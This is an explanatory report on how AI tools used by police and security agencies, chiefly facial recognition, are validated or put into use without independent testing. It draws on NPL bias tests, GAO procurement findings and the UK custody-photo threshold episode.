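# AI tools used by police, intelligence and inspection agencies before independent validation

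## What validation means for a security tool

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's test of face-matching software, showed that at some settings the software produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. British police were already using it to search their national archive of custody photographs.

Police forces, intelligence services and inspection agencies use AI software to compare faces, score people for risk, forecast burglaries, detect gunshots, scan bags and, more recently, summarise case files with the language models behind chatbots. The software turns data into a claim about a person, a place or an event, and an officer or analyst may act on it. An agency can buy and use such a tool before anyone has measured how often its claims are wrong. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional,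 2026) reports that researchers at Northumbria University counted 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales, with 27 live and about 34 in pilot or trial.

Validation means measuring, on cases like those the agency will face, whether a tool does its job well enough for its intended use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international standard that requires objective evidence about a specific intended use. The *Introduction* (2025) to the guidance on data-driven technologies from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls for evidence that a tool is "fit for the specific purpose intended". Both tie validation to a specific use, so a tool's good results on passport-style photographs do not validate it for blurred stills from a shop camera.

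Independent evaluation is validation by a body that neither sells the tool nor depends on its adoption. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, fits that description, although the Home Office and police bodies commission its tests. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) suggests that forces ask a supplier to pay for an independent evaluation, which it says would make the product more attractive to other forces. A university team paid this way would have nothing to sell, but its funder would have an interest in the result.

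Deployment means using a tool in real operations that can affect people, including in a pilot. It excludes operational tests in which nobody acts on the output. British Transport Police, for example, describe their use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, as a trial. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reported that the force took the trial into London Underground stations in August 2026 and extended it to November. This trial counts as deployment because an alert can lead officers to stop a passenger.

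### Four questions about whether a tool works

People who say a tool "works" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The narrowest meaning of validation is that the software runs as specified. For example, the camera feed reaches the server, the search finishes, and the alert arrives before the person has walked out of sight. A system can pass every check of this kind and still flag the wrong person. Engineers usually call such checks verification, though the College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) also applies the term to laboratory tests of error rates.

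Testers measure accuracy separately, by running the tool on cases whose right answers they already know and counting the errors. The result holds for those cases but may not hold for the agency's own cameras, lighting, records and population. NIST treats that as a question of robustness, and for this reason wants accuracy figures to come from test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

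The last question is whether using the tool improves results, such as by finding more of the right people, reducing crime or saving hours of work. Even an accurate tool may not, because officers may ignore its alerts or might have found the same people without it. The College of Policing's *Embed* (2025) separates technical evaluation, which looks only at the tool, from process evaluation of how staff use it and outcome evaluation of what the project achieved. It warns that some tools do well in tests but fail to deliver in operation.

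Measuring a tool's benefit requires comparing results with what would have happened without it. The College prefers a randomised trial, which assigns people or areas to the tool by chance. Where that is impractical, evaluators can compare how two groups changed over the same period, one with the tool and one without. Agencies often publish weaker evidence. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, led to more than 170 arrests, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. The arrests resulted directly from the deployments, but the fall in crime may or may not have, since a before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed in Croydon that year.

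### False alerts, missed cases and the base rate

A false positive is an alert, match or flag for a person or event that the tool should not have flagged. A false negative is one that it should have flagged and did not. The base rate is the share of the people or events screened that really are what the tool looks for. Someone holding an alert needs a further quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct:

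PPV = true alerts / all alerts

Police guidance, such as the College of Policing's *Precision and recall* (2025), often uses "precision" for the share of cases flagged by a tool that are real. Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the tool catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

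| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
| No alert | 2 | about 99,880 | about 99,882 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 18/118, or about 15%, so an officer who treated every alert as correct would be wrong about 85 times in 100. The invented tool's error rates are reasonable. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) uses the same 90% and 0.1% to explain its measures, and the College's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, so the invented tool is exactly at the limit.

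The low PPV comes from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real cases detected and *f* the share of everyone else wrongly flagged, then:

PPV = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same tool's positive predictive value (PPV) would rise to about 64% if the crowd contained 200 watchlisted people instead of 20, and fall below 2% if it contained only two.

The same table shows why overall accuracy, meaning correct results out of all results, is a poor measure for rare events. The invented tool is right about 99,898 times in 100,000, or 99.9%, but a switched-off camera, which never raises an alert, would be right 99.98% of the time. The College tells forces not to use overall accuracy for tools of this kind.

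Two deployments show how much the choice of denominator, alerts or faces scanned, affects the result. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the 2,077 live facial recognition alerts at London's Metropolitan Police were true, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is a PPV of 99.5%. The force scanned more than three million faces, which gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, the figure in BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its false alert rate was also 0.0003%, but its PPV was zero.

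A single alert is far too little evidence to judge the station cameras ineffective. Very few people on the watchlist may have walked past them, or the software may have missed some who did. The published counts are consistent with both explanations. But the false alert rate alone would not have shown the difference.

### Setting the threshold

Face-matching software gives each pair of images a similarity score, and the agency sets the threshold score above which the tool reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

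The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off for one live system. Its data came from 401 volunteers who made just under 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The table shows what the laboratory's error rates, scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images, would produce in the invented crowd of 100,000, which includes 20 wanted people.

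| Threshold | Share of watchlisted people recognised | False alert rate | True alerts in the invented crowd | False alerts in the invented crowd | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 18.8 | 120 | 14% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18.3 | 53 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 17.9 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17.3 | 5 | 78% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 loses between one and two true alerts and removes about 115 false ones. At 63, the laboratory saw no false alerts, and recognition fell to 83.1%. However, these rates are based on small counts, with 48 false alerts at threshold 45, seven at 55 and two at 60. The PPVs in the lower rows could therefore easily be fairly inaccurate, and seeing no false alerts in 4,000 walks does not prove that the rate is zero.

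The false alert rate also depends on the size of the watchlist and on who walks past. Every extra image is another chance of a mistaken resemblance, and the laboratory expects a list ten times as long to produce about ten times as many false alerts. At threshold 50 with 18,000 images, the overall rate is 1 in 1,900, comfortably within the College's limit of 1 in 1,000. For Black women, the laboratory estimated a rate of 0.267%, or about 1 in 375, which is well over the limit, though the estimate has a wide margin of error.

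No measurement can settle where the threshold should go, because that depends on how serious each kind of error is. The College contrasts a missed warning that leaves someone at risk of death with a false positive that sends burglary-prevention leaflets to an extra postcode. A strict setting also has drawbacks for an agency's own workload and results. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces objected to a more accurate version of the national photo search because it gave them fewer potential suspects.

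### Why a headline figure does not predict field performance

A supplier's accuracy claim usually leaves out the threshold, the size of the database and the kind of search. The test of the police photo archive's software shows how much these details matter. When the person in the picture was in the database and no threshold was applied, the software ranked the correct photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. But police also search for people whose photographs they do not hold, and at a threshold of 0.7 the software returned at least one false candidate in 32.6% of test searches of this kind. At 0.9 it returned no false candidates, but the share of correct identifications fell to 91.9%. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much material from street cameras.

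Laboratory rankings are better evidence than advertising. NIST runs large comparative tests of face recognition algorithms, and the College calls them a good starting point but tells forces to find out how the results relate to the algorithm they run. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm was a strong performer, but still commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to measure it in policing conditions. A company's current ranking may also be for a newer version than the one police use. The police archive ran a 2020 release that the manufacturer had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

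The same software at the same threshold can perform differently from one street to another. In the Corsight test at threshold 55, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, perhaps partly because the mix of volunteers differed. Test conditions were also easier than those in ordinary police work. The days were bright and sunny, and the organisers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the walks, whereas a wanted person's custody picture may be years old. The 89% figure is therefore closer to what the system can do in favourable conditions than to a field result.

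### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures assume that someone can say which outputs were correct. In security work that is often the hardest part.

Missed cases are the clearest gap in the record, because nothing is logged when a wanted person walks past a camera without triggering an alert. The College notes that the only way to measure misses in live facial recognition is to put known people on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd. In the Corsight test, staff scanned volunteers' barcoded badges at each walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when. Few other security tools have an equivalent test. For example, an agency cannot easily plant a known terrorist in its intelligence files to see whether a tool finds them.

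Some alerts are also never checked. In the College's terms, an alert is "true" when staff judge that the two images show the same person, and "confirmed" only after an officer has spoken to that person. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 15 alerts in the city centre on 12 December 2025, 13 of them confirmed true and two true but unconfirmed. Observers from Big Brother Watch have described London deployments in which officers did not stop the person but the log sometimes still recorded a true match. A PPV that includes such entries partly reflects how confident the operators were in the match.

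Forecasting tools are hard to validate because police data are incomplete. Many crimes go unreported, as the College of Policing's *Evolve* (2025) points out, so a burglary forecast may have been right even if the data don't support it, and one that matches the data may only have predicted where people call the police. Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If officers patrol a street and no burglary follows, the warning may have been false or the patrol may have prevented a burglary.

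There may be no single right answer against which to check the output of chatbots and other general-purpose AI. Two competent officers, for example, will summarise the same interview differently. The College suggests giving the same transcripts to the tool and to a member of staff who does the job routinely, then asking an expert to choose between the results without knowing which is which. Participants in a workshop that informed PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026) wanted tests to use data from actual police record systems, because synthetic or tidied-up files can leave out the features that make real ones difficult.

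## How untested tools come into use

A government agency normally buys something by writing down what it needs, inviting offers, comparing them and signing a contract. Someone can ask for test results at each step, but the process is slow. Senior officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that a conventional federal contract can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). AI tools can reach staff faster by several other routes, most of which don't require anyone to show that the tool works before people start using it.

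### Pilots, free trials and grants

In a pilot, an agency uses the tool for a limited time and then decides whether to keep it. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten operational trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019 and adopted it permanently in January 2020. By the end of a pilot, a force may have trained staff, defended the tool in public and made some arrests with it, so stopping can look like a loss even if nobody has established how well the tool performs.

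Many AI pilots never reach production. Microsoft figures cited in the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) suggest that 57% of public-sector agencies worldwide are running several AI proof-of-concept projects, but only 12% have moved such projects into production. The institute is a US research organisation, and Microsoft helped pay for the meeting of police leaders that the paper draws on.

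A free trial lets an agency use a tool without buying it, so no procurement officer asks what the agency is getting for its money. At the Nice Carnival in 2019, for example, a supplier gave the city's police free face recognition software for a three-day test. Grants can have a similar effect, because the force does not have to justify the tool against other uses of its own budget. But a funder can also require evidence, as when the London trials received money on condition that independent academics evaluated them.

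### Features, services and borrowed contracts

Some AI comes with software that an agency chose for another reason. The General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's purchasing, bought a program for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot the agency had not requested. A maintenance chatbot can do little harm, but the same thing could happen with a police records system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warns that such purchases may lack contract terms on AI, which exposes the agency to unexpected costs and to "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. An agency that never wrote requirements for the AI also has no agreed standard to test it against.

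Agencies often buy AI as a service, where the supplier runs the model and the agency receives only the output. Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services. An agency can validate a service by testing it on its own cases, but the result may not hold once the supplier changes the model. GSA officials run the same set of tests on successive versions of the chatbots they offer to other agencies, partly to see whether a new version justifies its price.

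The supplier may not know much about the model either. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed companies that sell AI to US local governments. Many build on models such as GPT-4 from larger developers, and could not answer questions about the training data because they had no access to that information.

Agencies also reuse each other's tools and contracts. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bought a department-wide licence for face-matching software, including for identity checks at airports. Good results at an airport would not validate the software for the department's other uses.

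Buying a tool through an existing contract can prevent an agency from requiring tests. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster risks. A new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines, so FEMA ordered the tool through an existing one. Officials told GAO that under that contract's terms they could not require the supplier to carry out tests after the award.

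### Tools that staff bring or build

Officers sometimes use AI tools that their agency has not approved. In April 2026 the National Policing Institute brought together leaders from 13 US police agencies, most of them on the West Coast. Several had discovered AI in workflows without formal approval from their agencies. Officers were using it on personal devices and accounts, and in some cases acting on what it produced. Police in New Zealand have also used unapproved models. An agency cannot validate a tool it does not know about, and it may first learn of an error from a defence lawyer.

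At the same meeting, 83% of agencies reportedly had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and 44% had provided no AI training. Neither percentage is possible with 13 agencies, but both would fit 18 respondents, so the institute probably counted people, some of them from the same agency. The sample is small either way, and leaders who accept an invitation to discuss AI are likely to come from agencies that already use it.

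Staff can now also build tools themselves. A deputy at the San Diego County Sheriff's Office spent two weekends writing a program that transcribes jail interviews, and the office now uses it. The National Policing Institute presents this as a success and gives a projected cost of under $100,000 a year, but no error rate. An office that builds its own tool avoids a supplier's sales pitch, but the evaluation still isn't independent, because the people who would check the program work for the office that made it.

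### What federal buyers told GAO

The GAO review examined 13 AI purchases: four at the Department of Defense, four at DHS, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. The 13 included face comparison at airport security, detection of unusual activity on computer networks, and Maven, a Pentagon programme that searches images for potential targets for people to assess. Others were unrelated to security, such as a tool for detecting seizures. GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so they cannot show how common any problem is across government.

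Officials at all five departments and agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST staff said that no well-defined universal tests exist because AI services are so varied and complex. All five also reported limited access to the data scientists, software engineers and other experts needed to design tests of their own. At Veterans Affairs, this shortage made it hard to set criteria for choosing between suppliers. Money can also be an obstacle; the FBI, for example, has had no budget for testing. Agencies have to keep testing after the purchase because a model's performance can deteriorate.

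The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, because the contracts had not specified them clearly. They have since begun adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. The programme also gave fairly small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before making larger purchases. This method lets an agency start early without committing itself to a tool that fails.

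Even when staff discover a weakness, the next user may not hear of it. FEMA staff found that a model the agency used to assess building damage from aerial images did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of this, and FEMA then continued with the supplier for another 12 months. GAO pointed out that other FEMA staff using the contract might never learn of these problems. By February 2026 DHS had retired both this tool and the one for drafting plans.

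Veterans Affairs handled the decision better. It dropped a tool meant to detect signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses because the tool did not improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. But it did not record the lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies whose purchases it studied require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and send them to a shared repository run by GSA. All four agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Sharing these lessons should help later buyers avoid known mistakes, but the recommendations would not require an agency to test a tool before using it. The review is good evidence of how testing gets left out during a purchase, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because GAO did not count how many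 of the 13 tools had passed an independent test before use.

### What suppliers disclose

A buyer that cannot run its own tests has to rely heavily on what the supplier tells it. Kuehnert and colleagues studied one attempt to get suppliers to disclose more, the "AI FactSheet" used by the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies. It asks suppliers 23 open questions, including some about training data, performance and independent evaluations. The researchers analysed 39 FactSheets completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers on several topics from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for substantive disclosure.

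Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets received the top score for describing intended use and its limits. Twenty-two received the lowest score for describing training data, with answers as vague as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one contained no performance results, though most of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

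The performance figures that suppliers did give were hard to use. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying what the questions were or who judged the answers. None of the suppliers had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report, but a tool that saves that much time can still put false statements into the report.

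A supplier that left a box empty may still have run tests. Suppliers told the researchers that anything they write to a government may become public under records laws and reach their competitors. Many also treated the FactSheet as marketing, which is understandable because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry where customers look for products. The coalition mainly checks answers for completeness rather than accuracy. The study therefore measures what buyers can learn from these documents, and suppliers know more than that. It also covers local government products in general, including chatbots for residents and tools for reviewing permits, so the shares could differ for police technology.

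The researchers advise governments to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation, and to add independent audits, system testing and pilots in a controlled setting. One agency at the National Policing Institute meeting had examined the data behind a supplier's claims of success and found a fundamental flaw in the method. That agency had someone who knew enough to check, but many agencies cannot count on having such staff.

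### The tools in use in England and Wales

Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, listed the machine-learning tools they could find, from neighbourhood policing to probation. They searched public sources and interviewed 16 people, including nine officers from seven police forces. The December 2025 version lists 58 tools, and the count reported in 2026 was 70.

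| Stage of use | Share of the 58 tools |
|---|---|
| Deployed | 33% |
| Trialled | 38% |
| Experimental | 12% |
| Unknown | 16% |

Officers may also have acted on the output in some of the trials. The share of tools that have affected real people is therefore probably between a third and about 70%, with the higher figure assuming that officers acted on the output in every trial. Even researchers who study the subject full time could not establish what stage a further 16% of the tools had reached.

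Outside companies supplied 57% of the tools. Police forces or other criminal justice bodies developed 22% themselves, and 9% came from work with universities. Taka and colleagues suggest that forces turn to companies because many lack the resources to host, maintain and evaluate software. If so, the forces that rely most on a supplier's account of its product are also the least able to check it.

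Most of the tools are for the early stages of a case. The researchers assigned 43 of them to investigation and only two to charging decisions, though one tool can appear at several stages. They think this may reflect greater caution as a case nears court. An early error can still be serious, because it may determine whom the police investigate.

The list does not show how many tools have passed an independent evaluation, because its entries include details such as purpose, users and developer but not test results. The researchers found little evaluation of any kind for generative tools, which draft statements or summarise documents, apart from a pilot in Hertfordshire. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete. Some people declined interviews, and tools that forces have never made public are the hardest to find.

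### Does early use produce the evidence?

Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, argues for using tools before the evidence is complete. Campaigners and some academics want to ban police facial recognition in public places, or suspend it until better rules exist. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, replies that a ban or moratorium would prevent the experience needed to write good rules, including evidence about bias. Had Britain followed such advice, he argues, police would not have learned how to deploy the technology safely, arrested more than 900 wanted people with it in a single year, or carried out two independent audits of how fairly it works.

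In the same submission, Gikay also calls for a regulator that could require independent testing before deployment and recertify tools periodically. He wants stronger evidence for software that recognises clothing or belongings before police bring it fully into operational use. His earlier article, *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, recommends step-by-step changes to existing law, such as national rules on watchlists. So he disagrees with supporters of a moratorium mainly about what should happen while the rules and tests are still missing.

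His argument is strongest on benefits. Laboratory tests can't show whether officers respond well to alerts, or whether a force finds more wanted people with cameras than without them, so someone has to try the tool in real work.

The case for deploying first is much weaker on accuracy and bias. The National Physical Laboratory tested the photo archive's software and a live system, and neither test required police to stop a member of the public. A moratorium on operational use would have allowed both tests, unless it also banned volunteer trials. Police interest in the technology may have created the demand for such tests, but that is a reason to commission them before deployment.

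German authorities did something similar at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. They recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and gave them transmitters that recorded when they passed the cameras, so the organisers could count missed faces as well as false alerts. They also compared software from three suppliers. In January 2020 the interior ministry decided not to install face recognition at stations and airports for the time being. Critics questioned whether ordinary passengers, who shared the space with the volunteers, had been able to avoid the cameras. The trial also could not show whether face recognition would help to catch anyone.

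The British trials put real suspects on the watchlists, so they might have filled that gap. In London, police approached people on 27 occasions after an alert, and ten of the alerts proved correct. These figures give some indication of how often alerts were false, but not of how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, or how many of the nine people arrested would have been found anyway. South Wales Police carried out 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020. Its evaluators at Cardiff University could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, but they ran a separate controlled test of image quality that led the force to adjust its watchlists. A study led by the University of Birmingham found that British and European trials had failed to demonstrate clear benefits, according to the university's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*.

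More deployments of the same kind would not have fixed this, because a force has to plan any comparison with ordinary policing before deployment starts. Without that comparison, the 900 arrests that Gikay cites do not show how much the cameras added. His argument also hardly applies to a chatbot that officers use privately, or a feature that came with other software, because nobody is collecting evidence in those cases.

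When France's Parliament authorised an experiment for the 2024 Olympics with software that analyses security-camera footage for events such as sudden crowd movements, it also required a report from an independent committee, the Comité d’évaluation de l’expérimentation. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a speaker quoted the report as saying that performance was hard to assess and varied from one use to another, and that results for crowd movements were still uncertain.

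The French Sénat concluded that these results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. It saw good reasons to extend the experiment, including unanimous praise from the technology's users. Such praise is weak evidence that a tool detects what it should, since users rarely learn what it missed. The extension now runs to March 2027. In *Amendement N°CL318*, the Socialist deputies Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues read the evaluations as proof of failure and proposed deleting a further extension from a new security bill. Their amendment passed. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale then sought to restore the extension, which would let an experiment designed for the 2024 Olympics run until 31 December 2030.

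## Searching police photo archives for a suspect

British police had used face-matching software to search their national photo archive for about ten years when the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned an independent test of the software's errors. In this kind of search, called retrospective facial recognition, police take an image from an earlier event, such as a still from a shop camera, and look for the same face in a stored collection. Officials and journalists have since published enough to trace the British case from the first tests to the choice of a replacement.

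### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. It then compares this template with the template of each photograph in the archive and gives each pair a similarity score. Two pictures of the same person should score higher than pictures of two different people, but a blurred image or a turned head can make a true match score no higher than a stranger who looks similar.

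The software returns the highest-scoring photographs as a candidate list. The maximum number of candidates and the score threshold control the list's length. With a threshold, the list may be empty, but without one the software fills it with the closest faces, even if the archive has no picture of the person. Each supplier has its own scoring scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product cannot be compared with 3,500 in another.

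A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who should look for other evidence. A false match mainly puts at risk people whom police once photographed in custody, perhaps years ago, and who resemble the suspect. Police should have deleted some of these photographs. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police were holding custody images unlawfully, and in February 2023 the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, Fraser Sampson, estimated that police still held "probably several million" of these images, according to Computer Weekly.

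### Ten years of use before an independent test

The Police National Database opened in 2011 and combines records from every UK police force and from bodies such as the National Crime Agency. Face search was added in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the later laboratory test. By the end of 2025 the database held about 19 million custody photographs, and forces and other agencies ran around 25,000 face searches a month.

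The Home Office, which bought the software, tested the upgraded search itself in 2022. Wilding and Boffey report that it returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups. The ministry had therefore seen signs of bias before it commissioned an independent test in winter 2023. At the time, it was working to increase the number of searches significantly.

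An independent test could have come sooner, because the necessary photographs had existed since 2022. London's Metropolitan Police collected them that year for the National Physical Laboratory's test of the force's own NEC software. Science & Technology in Policing reported in 2023 that this test found no demographic variation in archive searches.

### How the laboratory tested the Cognitec software

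To test the national archive's software, made by Cognitec, the National Physical Laboratory reused the same photographs. They show 401 people aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Each person posed for custody-style pictures and for snapshots with a phone and a digital camera, and almost all also took selfies. The laboratory placed one custody-style picture of each person among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Black women, white women, Asian men, Black men and white men.

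The laboratory counted how often the software found the person's picture in the 3,513 searches where this test archive contained it. Another 3,914 searches were for people who were not in the archive, so any candidate was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches in which at least one candidate scored above the threshold. The table gives this rate by group, with the share of correct identifications in the last column.

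| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women | Correct identifications, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

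At 0.8, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Asian men had a rate of 5.3%. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 shrinks the gap between Black and white people from 39 percentage points to about five. But the ratio between their rates grows from about four to one to more than a hundred to one, because the rate for white people falls almost to zero first. The difference in percentage points is the better guide to how many more people end up on a list by mistake. The ratio at 0.8 is also very imprecise, because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself and the true figure for Black women could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

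At a setting of 0.9, which produced no false positives, the software missed people in some groups more often than others. It identified 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The rate for Black men was 83%. Missed matches matter less for fairness than false positives, because they put nobody under suspicion, but they can leave a crime unsolved.

Who appears on the lists also depends on which groups police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the probe images had the same mix of race and sex as recent arrests in England and Wales. Black women were about 1% of those arrested but 9% of the false candidates at the top of a list. Asian men were 7% of those arrested and 27% of these false candidates, while white men were 69% of those arrested and 29% of the false candidates.

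These rates probably won't hold exactly in the real archive, which is about 100 times as large as the test archive and probably much less balanced. If its photographs follow the same arrest figures, it contains about 13 million pictures of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test archive, and about 190,000 of Black women, roughly six times as many. More pictures of similar-looking people mean more false matches, so false positives would probably be more common for everyone than in the test, and would increase most for white men. The gap between groups could therefore be narrower than the table suggests. Correcting for this would require a test on the full archive, or at least on one with the same mix of people.

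### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that the laboratory shared its initial findings with her department in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey reported that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

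The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024.

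The published figures count potential matches without separating the right ones from the wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. With the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost about eight correct identifications in every hundred and removed every false positive. Most of the lost leads would have been false if police images produced similar results, but they often don't. A true match from a dark or blurred still may score well below 0.9, so the higher threshold could also have hidden many real suspects. The council could have checked this by rerunning searches from past cases at both thresholds, using cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity.

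Figures from Scotland suggest that few searches produce a useful lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 face searches that Police Scotland ran on the national database, or about 1.5%. The reviewers concluded that the technology was of limited overall effectiveness. The 57 are presumably matches that officers thought worth pursuing, which would explain why the share is so far below the council's 56%. If so, operators discard nearly all the candidates they see, and a threshold that cuts the number of lists by three quarters might lose fewer useful leads than it appears to. However, the Scottish searches may not be typical of those in England and Wales.

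The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the threshold now in use, but the Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the software would find a person who is in the archive in over 99% of searches. This suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, because the software achieved that rate only in that range in the laboratory's test. At those thresholds, the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, reports in its blog post *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that UK police ran 291,341 archive searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. It cites the police inspectorate for these figures. Only 14% of searches returned a possible match under the stricter setting, so forces had probably not gone back to it.

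### Fourteen months until publication

The public did not learn of the bias for more than a year after the reversal, and during that time officials encouraged police forces to search more. In spring 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The inspectorate wanted forces to adopt a rule by June requiring officers to check images against the national database before closing an investigation.

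The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October. The Home Office published the report on 4 December, the same day it opened a public consultation on a new legal framework for facial recognition. About a week later, Wilding and Boffey revealed the episode with the threshold.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only days before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued on 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had found out the previous week. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarification. By then, the Home Office had had the initial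 findings for about 20 months, and police chiefs had made and reversed their decision without the ICO, which could have questioned it.

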